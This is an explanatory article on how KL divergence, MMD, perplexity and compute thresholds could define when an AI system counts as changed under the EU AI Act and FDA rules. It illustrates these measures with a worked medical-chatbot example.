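# Setting thresholds for distribution shift in AI governance: what values of KL divergence and maximum mean discrepancy mean

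## What is distribution shift, and what would a threshold on it do?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test an AI system and the data it later receives or the outputs it later produces. It matters for governance because approval rests on evidence from a particular time and place. For example, a hospital that tests a diagnostic tool on its own patients learns how the tool performs on those patients, but a new clinic or a software update can make that evidence out of date. A regulator could set a threshold for shift and require that the system be assessed again once the measured shift passes it. KL divergence and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) are two of several ways to measure shift, but none of them determines where to set the threshold.

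Suppose a health authority approves a medical-advice chatbot after testing it on a set of questions, 90% about everyday symptoms and 10% about doses of medicines. A year later, a chain of pharmacies links to the chatbot, and dose questions rise to 30%. The developer later replaces the underlying language model. The authority must decide whether the chatbot has changed enough to need another review.

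In this setting, a probability distribution is a list of everything users might ask and how often each question comes up. If the authority sorts questions into just two kinds, the list at approval has two entries, 0.9 and 0.1. The full distribution gives a probability, usually tiny, to every sentence someone might type. Nobody can write out that list, so the authority knows it only through samples, here the chatbot's logs. The data or outputs from the time of approval make up the reference distribution, and the authority compares later data or outputs with it.

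### What can shift

The authority could compare this month's questions with those from approval. That needs only the logs, and it would quickly pick up the pharmacies' customers. The authority could also compare this month's answers with those from approval, but answers change both when the questions change and when the developer changes the model, so a difference wouldn't show which had changed. Or it could put one fixed list of questions to the old model and the new one. Any difference beyond the ordinary randomness of a chatbot's wording would then come from the update. A rule has to specify which comparison it means, because if the developer swaps the model while the public keeps asking the same things, the distance between inputs stays at zero, however differently the new model answers.

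None of the three comparisons checks whether the chatbot's answers are correct. Suppose a medicines agency halves the recommended dose of a common painkiller for older people. If the public keeps asking the same kinds of questions and the chatbot keeps answering them as before, many of its answers will now be wrong.

Researchers write X for the input and Y for the right answer. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) call a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, feature drift. They call a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of right answers for a given input, concept drift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it covariate shift when P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons of them. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*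 (2023) examines the case in which P(X) stays the same and the boundary between the classes moves. This happens, for example, when doctors lower the blood-pressure reading that counts as high. The distribution of readings doesn't change, so any distance between the old and new input distributions is zero.

Hospitals have faced both changes at once. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising false alarms. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the failure to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed both the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A monitor of inputs could have detected the new mix of patients, but not the change in what a fever indicated.

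Their letter also lists a less obvious example, the adoption of high-sensitivity tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Once a hospital adopts these tests, doctors must interpret a detectable result differently. Two Toronto hospitals made that upgrade in February 2015. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested for a resulting shift by applying an MMD test to the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, and found none. The upgrade may have made no difference to the model, or the test may have failed to detect the difference.

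Even when a change appears in the inputs, its effect on a model's performance can depend on its cause. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. In one experiment they lowered the recorded activity of users by adding more people who rarely listened. In another they simulated a database fault that set activity to zero for a random half of the records. They then tried to estimate the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) without using the new outcomes. A method that assumes a change in the population was off by only 0.01 on average when the population had changed. Under the database fault it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming no change.

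### Two ways to measure the distance

KL divergence starts from the probabilities that two distributions, P and Q, give to the same outcome. Take the ratio of the two probabilities, then its logarithm, and average the result over outcomes drawn from P:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For the chatbot, let P be the later mix of questions (0.7 symptoms, 0.3 doses) and Q the mix at approval (0.9 and 0.1). Symptom questions contribute 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.176, and dose questions contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.330. The sum is 0.154 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Since e^0.154 is about 1.17, a later question is, by geometric mean, about 1.17 times as probable under the later mix as under the mix at approval.

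The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on which one comes first. With the mix at approval first, the same change comes to 0.116 nats. If users begin to ask about even one category to which the reference distribution gives zero probability, the ratio divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, however closely the other categories match.

MMD takes another route. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest gap that any function from a chosen family of smooth functions can show between its average on one distribution and its average on the other. In practice the family comes from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two data points are, and the definition then reduces to three averages:

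$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathrm{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathrm{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are two independent draws from one distribution, and y and y′ are two from the other. If the distributions match, points are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the terms cancel.

The simplest kernel for the chatbot equals 1 when two questions are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two later questions match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two questions from approval match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A later question and one from approval match with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The squared MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, and the MMD is its square root, 0.283. This value depends on the kernel and, for continuous data, also on the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how close two points must be to count as similar.

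KL divergence requires probabilities, while MMD requires only samples and a kernel. With two kinds of question, the authority can get the probabilities by counting, but this fails with free text because almost every question is unique. A generative model can instead supply a probability for each sentence. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, name perplexity, a score of how badly a language model predicts a text, as the standard proxy for how familiar the text is to the model. Gretton and colleagues found that their MMD test worked well on data with far more dimensions than data points, where they would expect estimates of the underlying probabilities to do very poorly.

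### From a distance to a duty to act

To use a threshold rule, people must choose a distance, estimate it from limited data, and decide what value requires action.

An estimated divergence can rise by chance even when nothing has changed. Suppose the authority samples 200 questions a month and dose questions still make up 10% of what people ask. In about one month in ten, they will make up 13% or more of the sample, which gives a divergence of roughly 0.005 nats or higher. Small samples can also hide real changes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) enriched a set of chest X-rays with male patients and tested for the change with MMD. The test detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but with 500 it detected nothing at any size of change they tried. Gretton and colleagues show that for any fixed sample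 size, there are pairs of different distributions that no test can reliably tell apart. Larger samples reduce these problems but are more expensive to collect, and a statistician can calculate how much data a given precision needs.

Data alone cannot settle what value should require action. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public list whose entries the OECD does not vet, recommends KL divergence for monitoring changes between training and deployment data but gives no value at which to act. The omission is understandable, because the right value depends on how a change affects people, which KL divergence does not measure.

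The clearest evidence that a larger shift need not mean worse performance comes from pathology. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that spots tumours in tissue images. Their reference was a set of images from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and they measured how far images from two other hospitals, each with its own scanner, lay from it. Because raw scores are hard to interpret, they divided each one by the average score of batches from the reference hospitals. By MMD, both new hospitals were about 25 times as far from the reference as those batches were on average. At one of them, the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, fell by about 0.25, which is a large drop given that guessing scores 0.5. At the other, it rose slightly. By Mahalanobis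 distance, the hospital where AUC rose was the further of the two, at about 270 times the baseline against 130.

Guan and Zhou call input shift an unsigned measure because it gives the size of a change but not whether the change helps or hurts. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, makes the same point about total variation, another common distance. In the pathology study, the model's outputs were more informative. Its predictions moved towards 50:50 at the hospital where it failed and away from 50:50 at the other, though two hospitals are too few to establish a general rule.

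The chatbot is a smaller example of the same thing. Suppose it gets 2% of symptom questions and 10% of dose questions wrong, for an overall error rate of 2.8% at approval. A second chatbot, which is receiving a growing share of sleep questions, gets 1% of those and 3% of all others wrong, so its overall error rate at approval is also 2.8%. In a third case, the mix of questions stays as it was at approval, but new guidance raises the share of wrong dose answers from 10% to 50%.

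| What changes | KL divergence of inputs (nats) | MMD of inputs | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose questions rise from 10% to 30% | 0.154 | 0.283 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Sleep questions rise from 10% to 30% | 0.154 | 0.283 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Guidance on doses changes, questions do not | 0 | 0 | 2.8% | 6.8% |

Even the columns of wrong answers don't show how much harm each error does. A wrong dose can put someone in hospital, while poor advice about bedtimes rarely does. Averages also hide which people are most affected. When the number of tests for a heart-failure marker changed at one Toronto hospital, Subasri and colleagues found that the mortality model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system.

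Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe a similar gap in automated driving. California has collected reports of disengagements, which occur when a car under test leaves automated mode. A company can count every disengagement correctly and still not know whether its cars are safer than a rival's, because the two companies may test on different roads and in different conditions.

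A threshold can trigger a needless review, which costs the developer money and takes up reviewers' time, or it can miss a change that harms people. Lowering the threshold reduces missed changes but triggers more needless reviews. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) handles this trade-off by capping the probability of a false alarm and then trying to detect real harm as quickly as possible. Its method tracks the model's performance instead of a distance between distributions, but someone must still decide how much degradation is too much.

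In the table, a threshold of 0.1 nats sends both the dose case and the sleep case to review, and a threshold of 0.2 sends neither. No threshold separates the two cases, and every threshold above zero misses the change in guidance. How much that matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Kore and colleagues want drift alarms to prompt people to collect correct answers for fresh cases and measure performance again, which is useful where such answers are slow or expensive to get. If the authority only has to spend an afternoon checking answers after each alarm, it can set a low threshold and accept many needless reviews. But if an alarm takes the chatbot offline, a needless one leaves patients without advice they may have come to rely on.

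## What makes an AI system count as changed under current rules?

The EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices both require a new review after certain changes to an AI system, but neither sets a statistical distance at which a system counts as changed. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's test is whether a change affects the system's compliance with the Act or its intended purpose. For general-purpose models, the European Commission uses a numerical threshold based on the computing power used to make the change. Researchers advising the Commission have worked out how to measure a change in behaviour, but leave the threshold to policymakers.

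### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (the company legally responsible for it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose.

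The definition covers only changes to the system, so it leaves out much of what a monitor of distribution shift would detect. Suppose the medical-advice chatbot counts as high-risk. When the pharmacies link to it and dose questions triple, nobody has altered the chatbot, so on an ordinary reading there is no substantial modification, however large the divergence. The same is true when new guidance on painkillers makes many of its answers wrong. The provider would still have a separate duty to monitor the chatbot after sale, and marketing it as a dosing tool might change its purpose. Replacing the underlying language model, by contrast, is clearly a change to the system.

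For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to draw the first assessment, because a broader one leaves fewer later changes that can trigger another.

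The Act is less clear about when a change affects compliance. Article 3(23) covers changes that do affect it, while Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers any change that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A large distance between the old and new models' answers would be a good reason to think that compliance may have changed, but it would not prove it, because a new model can answer very differently and just as accurately. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

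Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, but finds other cases harder:

- the retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises
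- it periodically retrains the tool on the most recent twelve months of applications
- it lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings
- the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool.

The distance between old and new applicants would be a poor guide to these cases. It would be large if the retailer began to rank accountants and drivers, even if the tool ranked them well, but zero if the retailer only lowered the cut-off, even though that would change who gets interviews.

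The idea of substantial modification comes from EU product law. Under the European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook, a modified product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. This test depends on whether risk rises or falls, which a distance between distributions does not measure, so an update that only reduces existing risks does not meet it.

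Article 96 of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which its AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not qualify, with quantitative thresholds "where feasible", but warns that rigid criteria could soon become outdated as the technology changes. The warning is reasonable, although CERRE's members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or advised the project and would benefit from flexible rules.

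The Commission has some time to write them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under Recital 177, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Whether the requirements apply to many older systems will therefore depend on the same unquantified test.

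### A third of the original compute

The language model behind the chatbot is a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and has no single intended purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. The law firm Freshfields explains that the modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes it has done so if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

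If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Even a company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

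A third is a great deal of compute. By a common approximation, training takes six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of text (a word or part of one). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. If the chatbot's developer retrained every parameter on 100 million tokens of medical text, it would use about 4.2 × 10^19, or one 50,000th of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 5 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional, so the threshold works as the Commission intended.

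The one-third rule is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, however. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give two reasons. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of data, can make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to that data, even when the set is tiny. A developer can also change what a system produces without any training, for example by adding a filter, rewriting its standing instructions or letting it retrieve documents. The rule also depends on who modifies the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that it applies to downstream companies, while the original provider's later versions remain part of the same model's lifecycle. Two identical updates can therefore have different legal effects, because the rule is meant to decide who must take on a provider's duties.

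Compute does have practical advantages, since a developer can estimate it before starting work and a regulator can check it against records. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare 15 criteria that could bring a modifier under regulation. These are the ones most relevant to measuring change:

| Possible trigger | What would set it off | Main weakness |
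|---|---|---|
| Compute or money spent | More than a fixed amount, or a share of what the original took | Misses cheap changes that remove safeguards; developers can stop just below the line |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | More than a fixed amount, or a share of the original data | Misses small harmful datasets and changes made without fine-tuning |
| Type of fine-tuning data | Material on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for example | Hard to separate from ordinary science |
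| Type of modification | A change to safety features or to the model's internals | Takes no account of the extent of the change |
| Gain in capability | New tasks, or much better benchmark scores | Requires tests, which are possible only after the change |
| Compute-equivalent gain | The extra training that would have improved the original as much | Difficult to measure and interpret |

Williams and colleagues list a "somewhat arbitrary" threshold as a disadvantage of six of the 15. None of the 15 compares the old model's outputs directly with the new one's. Capability gain comes closest, but it would miss a model that had become less accurate or less careful. Williams and colleagues propose combining a compute threshold with more general criteria, such as whether the modification may have created an unacceptable risk. They suggest setting the compute threshold high at first, for example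 at 10% of the level that brings original models under regulation. If that level were 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24, or about 30% of the Commission's larger fallback figure.

Hacker and Holweg also combine compute with risk. They would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a "consequence scan", based on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Either crossing the threshold or finding a major new risk would normally make the modifier a provider. Letting a model search a company's ordinary archive would not make the company a provider, but connecting the model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would. A company whose fine-tuning used little compute would still count as a provider if it had trained the model on news reports in a way that could lead the model to accuse real people of crimes.

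Their test catches dangerous changes that take few resources to make, but its results are somewhat harder to predict. They discuss a maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated manuals and could get a worker killed. They would leave that case to liability law, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and the model is unchanged. That is defensible, but a company could not have predicted it from the severity of the harm alone. They also considered treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed otherwise. That would tie the classification more closely to risk, but they think many small companies would lack the means to run the tests.

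### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could instead compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) offers two direct measures of behavioural change and a method for predicting such change from facts about the modification. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position.

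One measure uses capability profiles. Evaluators test a model on tasks graded by difficulty and estimate the level it reaches in each of four cognitive domains. They then compare the original profile, C_o, with the altered one, C_a. They could add up the differences in all the domains (the L1 distance) or take only the largest:

$$d_1 = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}| \qquad d_\infty = \max_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

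The choice of distance measure can change which of two updates counts as larger. If one update raises all four levels by 0.3 and another raises a single level by 1, the first is larger by L1 distance (1.2 versus 1.0) but smaller by maximum difference (0.3 versus 1.0).

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts every capability and because successive changes add up. If one update raises mathematics by 0.6 and the next raises language by 0.6, the L1 distance from the original is 1.2, while the maximum stays at 0.6. Changes add up this way only if later updates do not reverse earlier ones. Both distances treat a loss of ability the same as a gain, and both ignore a model's propensities, meaning what it is inclined to do. If an update made a model much more willing to help with dangerous requests without changing its abilities, both distances would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues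 suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave it for future work.

The other measure compares individual answers. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the probabilities that two models give to each option in a multiple-choice test. It compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected if the models were independent but equally accurate:

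$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

Here D is the set of questions, O(x) is the set of options for question x, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. Each term with a bar is the average probability that one model gives to the correct option. CAPA runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is the agreement expected of independent models.

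Suppose the old and new versions of the chatbot each answer 100 questions with four options, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions, and each is right alone on another 10. Both are wrong on the last 10, where they choose the same wrong option six times. The new version therefore gives a different answer to 24 of the 100 questions, although its accuracy is the same. If each chosen answer is treated as having probability 1, observed agreement is 0.76. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31.

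Conversely, a model's capability can rise while most of its answers stay the same, for example when it answers every question up to some level of difficulty as before but does much better on the next level. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore treat the two measures as largely independent.

One proposal is that a model could count as new when CAPA falls below a fixed threshold, but the formula can give an unchanged model a low score against itself. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to the correct option on every question and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)² = 0.653, which equals its expected agreement, so CAPA is 0. Any positive threshold would therefore classify the unchanged model as new. Only a model that is always certain of its answer scores 1 against itself.

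A comparison with MMD explains this. For each question, the sum of products in CAPA equals the average similarity between the two models' answers under a kernel that equals 1 when two answers match. CAPA leaves out the similarities within each model's own answers, which bring squared MMD to zero when nothing has changed. A regulator using the probability version would therefore need to score the original model against itself first and measure any fall from that score.

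CAPA also depends heavily on the choice of questions and is designed for multiple-choice tests. Goel and colleagues suggest a version for other formats but have not tested it. For these reasons, and because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles. But they regard the choice as normative, with profiles suited to broad changes and answer-level measures to narrow ones. The health authority might reasonably choose an answer-level measure, since it cares about a few kinds of answer, such as doses.

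Because testing every modified model would be expensive, they also consider what a regulator could infer from the modification itself. The regulator could record its cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, or the strength of the alteration, such as the share of parameters changed. Not all of these measures apply to every technique. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision, probably makes the model worse, but in their scheme only strength applies to it. The same amount of compute can also have very different effects, because adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

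To link such measures to behaviour, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a protocol of five steps for each technique:

1. Choose the measures that describe the alteration.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Run the experiments on a set of models.
4. Measure how far each capability profile moves.
5. If the measures predict that movement well enough, convert the threshold for profiles into one for the alteration.

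For quantisation, they suggest storing models such as LLaMA-7B, now small and old, at 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter and testing each version. They have not reported results, and a relationship found in small models might not hold in the largest.

The last step converts a threshold that someone must already have chosen. Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to choose one because they consider it mainly a policy decision. They add that data on how many altered models would count as new at each value could inform the choice. A regulator could use such data to estimate how many reviews to expect, but not how many would find a problem.

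### Changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the test for a change before making it. Changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally require a new submission to the FDA. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the manufacturer make such changes without another submission if they are described in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised.

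The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The protocol should include acceptance criteria that an update must meet before release. The chatbot's developer might promise to replace the language model only if the new one gets no more than 10% of a fixed set of dose questions wrong and does no worse for older patients than for others. The developer would have to go back to the FDA for a change outside the plan if it was significant enough to need a submission.

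The FDA's approach resembles the AI Act's exemption for planned changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how far fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. The FDA's approach does not depend on such a prediction, because the manufacturer tests each update after making it. It also ties the threshold to a particular device and kind of error, which a general distance measure cannot do. But the manufacturer proposes the criteria, so their usefulness depends on how closely the FDA examines them.

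A plan for changing one system can also leave out the effects on others. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and its scores become more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system now receives scores with a different distribution from those it was validated on, and its performance may get worse. The update is probably not a substantial modification of the scoring system, and the alarm system has not been modified at all. A monitor that compared the incoming scores with those from validation could detect the shift, and the hospital could then check whether the alarms still worked.

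## What does a KL divergence mean for a language model?

For a language model, KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting a text with the wrong probabilities. This loss is easier to interpret as a rise in perplexity. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token raises perplexity by 10.5%, for example from 8 to 8.84, and a divergence of 1 nat per token multiplies it by 2.72. The conversion is exact, but it requires two sets of probabilities for the same text. A given rise in perplexity can be harmless or dangerous.

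### From loss to perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was 1/8, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that averages 2.08 nats has a perplexity of about 8. It predicts as well as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

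Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every next word. Let P be the distribution that the text comes from and Q the model's distribution. For any text x,

$$-\ln Q(x) = -\ln P(x) + \ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Averaging both sides over texts drawn from P gives

$$\mathrm{E}_P[-\ln Q(x)] = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The left side is the model's average loss. H(P) is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor that knew P. The rest is the KL divergence from the text to the model. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, use this identity to explain why perplexity is a reliable way to compare models on one fixed set of text: the entropy is the same for all of them, so any difference in loss is a difference in divergence. For texts of L tokens, dividing by L and taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

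$$\text{perplexity} = e^{H(P)/L} \times e^{D(P\|Q)/L}$$

The chatbot's two kinds of question can be used to check this. Suppose a predictor still assigns the probabilities that were correct at approval (0.9 symptoms, 0.1 doses) after the mix has moved to 0.7 and 0.3. Its average loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765 nats per question. The entropy of the new mix is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611 nats. The difference is 0.154 nats, the same divergence as before. It raises perplexity from 1.84, the lowest possible for the new mix, to 2.15.

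### Extra bits and evidence

KL divergence also measures wasted storage. An ideal code uses −log₂ q bits for an outcome it assigns probability q, so a code built for the wrong distribution produces longer files. At 0.1 nats per token, the waste is 0.144 bits per token, so a 1,000-token text that would take 3,000 bits at a perplexity of 8 takes 3,144, or about 5% more. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a language model as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

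A third reading, more useful for monitoring, treats KL divergence as the average rate at which evidence of a shift accumulates. Suppose the authority sees questions one at a time and wants to know whether they come from the new mix or the old one. Each question multiplies the odds in favor of the new mix by the question's probability under the new mix divided by its probability under the old. The logarithms of these ratios add up, and when the new mix is the true one, they average D(new ‖ old) per question. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or 3.0 nats. That takes about 30 questions at 0.1 nats per question, and about 20 at the chatbot's 0.154.

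These are averages, and short runs vary a lot. If 20 questions are drawn from the new mix, the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the new mix only when six or more are about doses, which happens 58% of the time. About 11% of the time, three or fewer are about doses, and the evidence then favours the old mix.

| KL divergence (nats per token) | Perplexity multiplied by | A perplexity of 8 becomes | Extra bits per 1,000 tokens | Tokens needed, on average, for odds of 20 to 1 |
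|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.010 | 8.08 | 14 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 8.84 | 144 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.649 | 13.2 | 721 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.718 | 21.7 | 1,443 | 3 |

The same change can look small in one column and large in another. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token raises perplexity by only a tenth, yet a sentence or two is enough to tell the distributions apart. Even a divergence of 0.001 nats is obvious after a few thousand observations, which a busy chatbot may collect in an hour. How quickly the authority could notice a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it should act on it.

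### Two sets of probabilities

When the developer replaces the chatbot's language model, the authority can apply the scale directly. It has the old model answer a fixed list of questions, then measures each model's average loss per token on those answers. If the old model's answers are sampled from the same probabilities that it reports, its loss estimates their entropy, and the new model's extra loss estimates the KL divergence from old to new. If the old model has a perplexity of 3.0 on its own answers and the new one has 3.3, the estimated divergence is ln(3.3/3.0), or about 0.095 nats per token. The authority needs both models' token probabilities, which a commercial provider may not supply.

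KL divergence is harder to estimate for questions, because people write them and nobody knows their true probabilities. The authority could train one predictor on questions from the time of approval and another on later questions, then compare their losses on later questions that neither has seen. Franca and Tong similarly fit one data compressor to human text and another to machine text, then count the extra bits per byte that each needs to encode the other kind. Their compressors use only a limited stretch of preceding text, so they can miss differences over longer passages.

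An easier method is to run one fixed model over the old and new questions and compare the two perplexities. But perplexity depends on how hard the text is to predict as well as on the shift. Suppose the questions at approval have an entropy of 2.00 nats per token and the model's divergence from them is 0.08. Its loss is then 2.08 and its perplexity is about 8. Later, the pharmacies' customers send short, formulaic questions with an entropy of only 1.70. Questions of this kind are rare in the model's training data, so its divergence rises to 0.38. The loss is again 2.08, so the perplexity is unchanged.

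Perplexity can also differ widely between two collections of human writing. Franca and Tong report a perplexity of 17.1 for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 56.9 for LM1B, a collection of news sentences. The gap is ln(56.9/17.1), or 1.2 nats per token. Part of it may arise because GPT-2, the model usually used for scoring in such work, was trained on web pages much like those in OpenWebText. Isolated news sentences may also be harder to predict. The two perplexities alone are not enough to tell how much each cause contributes.

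Keeping the text fixed removes the problem, and a loss of this kind can then track performance well. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) measures the cross-entropy between the word frequencies of collections of training text and those of standard benchmarks. The lower a collection's cross-entropy, the better the models trained on it scored. The measure counts whole words, so it does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens, but it ignores word order.

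Companies that rent a model through an online interface often cannot see its probabilities, and the provider may replace it without telling them. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to detect such a replacement from the text alone. Its baseline uses GPT-2 to score news stories, some by various OpenAI models and some by human journalists at Reuters, and compares the mean perplexities. This mean can stay the same when the model changes, because two models can write quite different stories that GPT-2 predicts equally well. The paper's main method compares whole distributions of features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and it could tell models apart. Its threshold is a significance level, which limits false alarms, rather than an amount of perplexity.

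### Equal perplexity, different answers

Two models can also have the same perplexity on a fixed text and still behave differently. Suppose the old model gives probability 0.4 to each token in a two-token text, and the new one gives 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to the second. The geometric mean is 0.4 for both models, so both have a perplexity of 2.5. If each token has only one alternative, the KL divergence from the old model to the new one is 0.105 nats at the first token and 0.382 at the second, or 0.24 on average.

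Perplexity on an outside text compares the old and new models with the text, not with each other. The difference between their losses is D(P ‖ new) − D(P ‖ old), where P is the distribution of the text. This difference is zero whenever the two models have the same divergence from P, even if they are far from each other.

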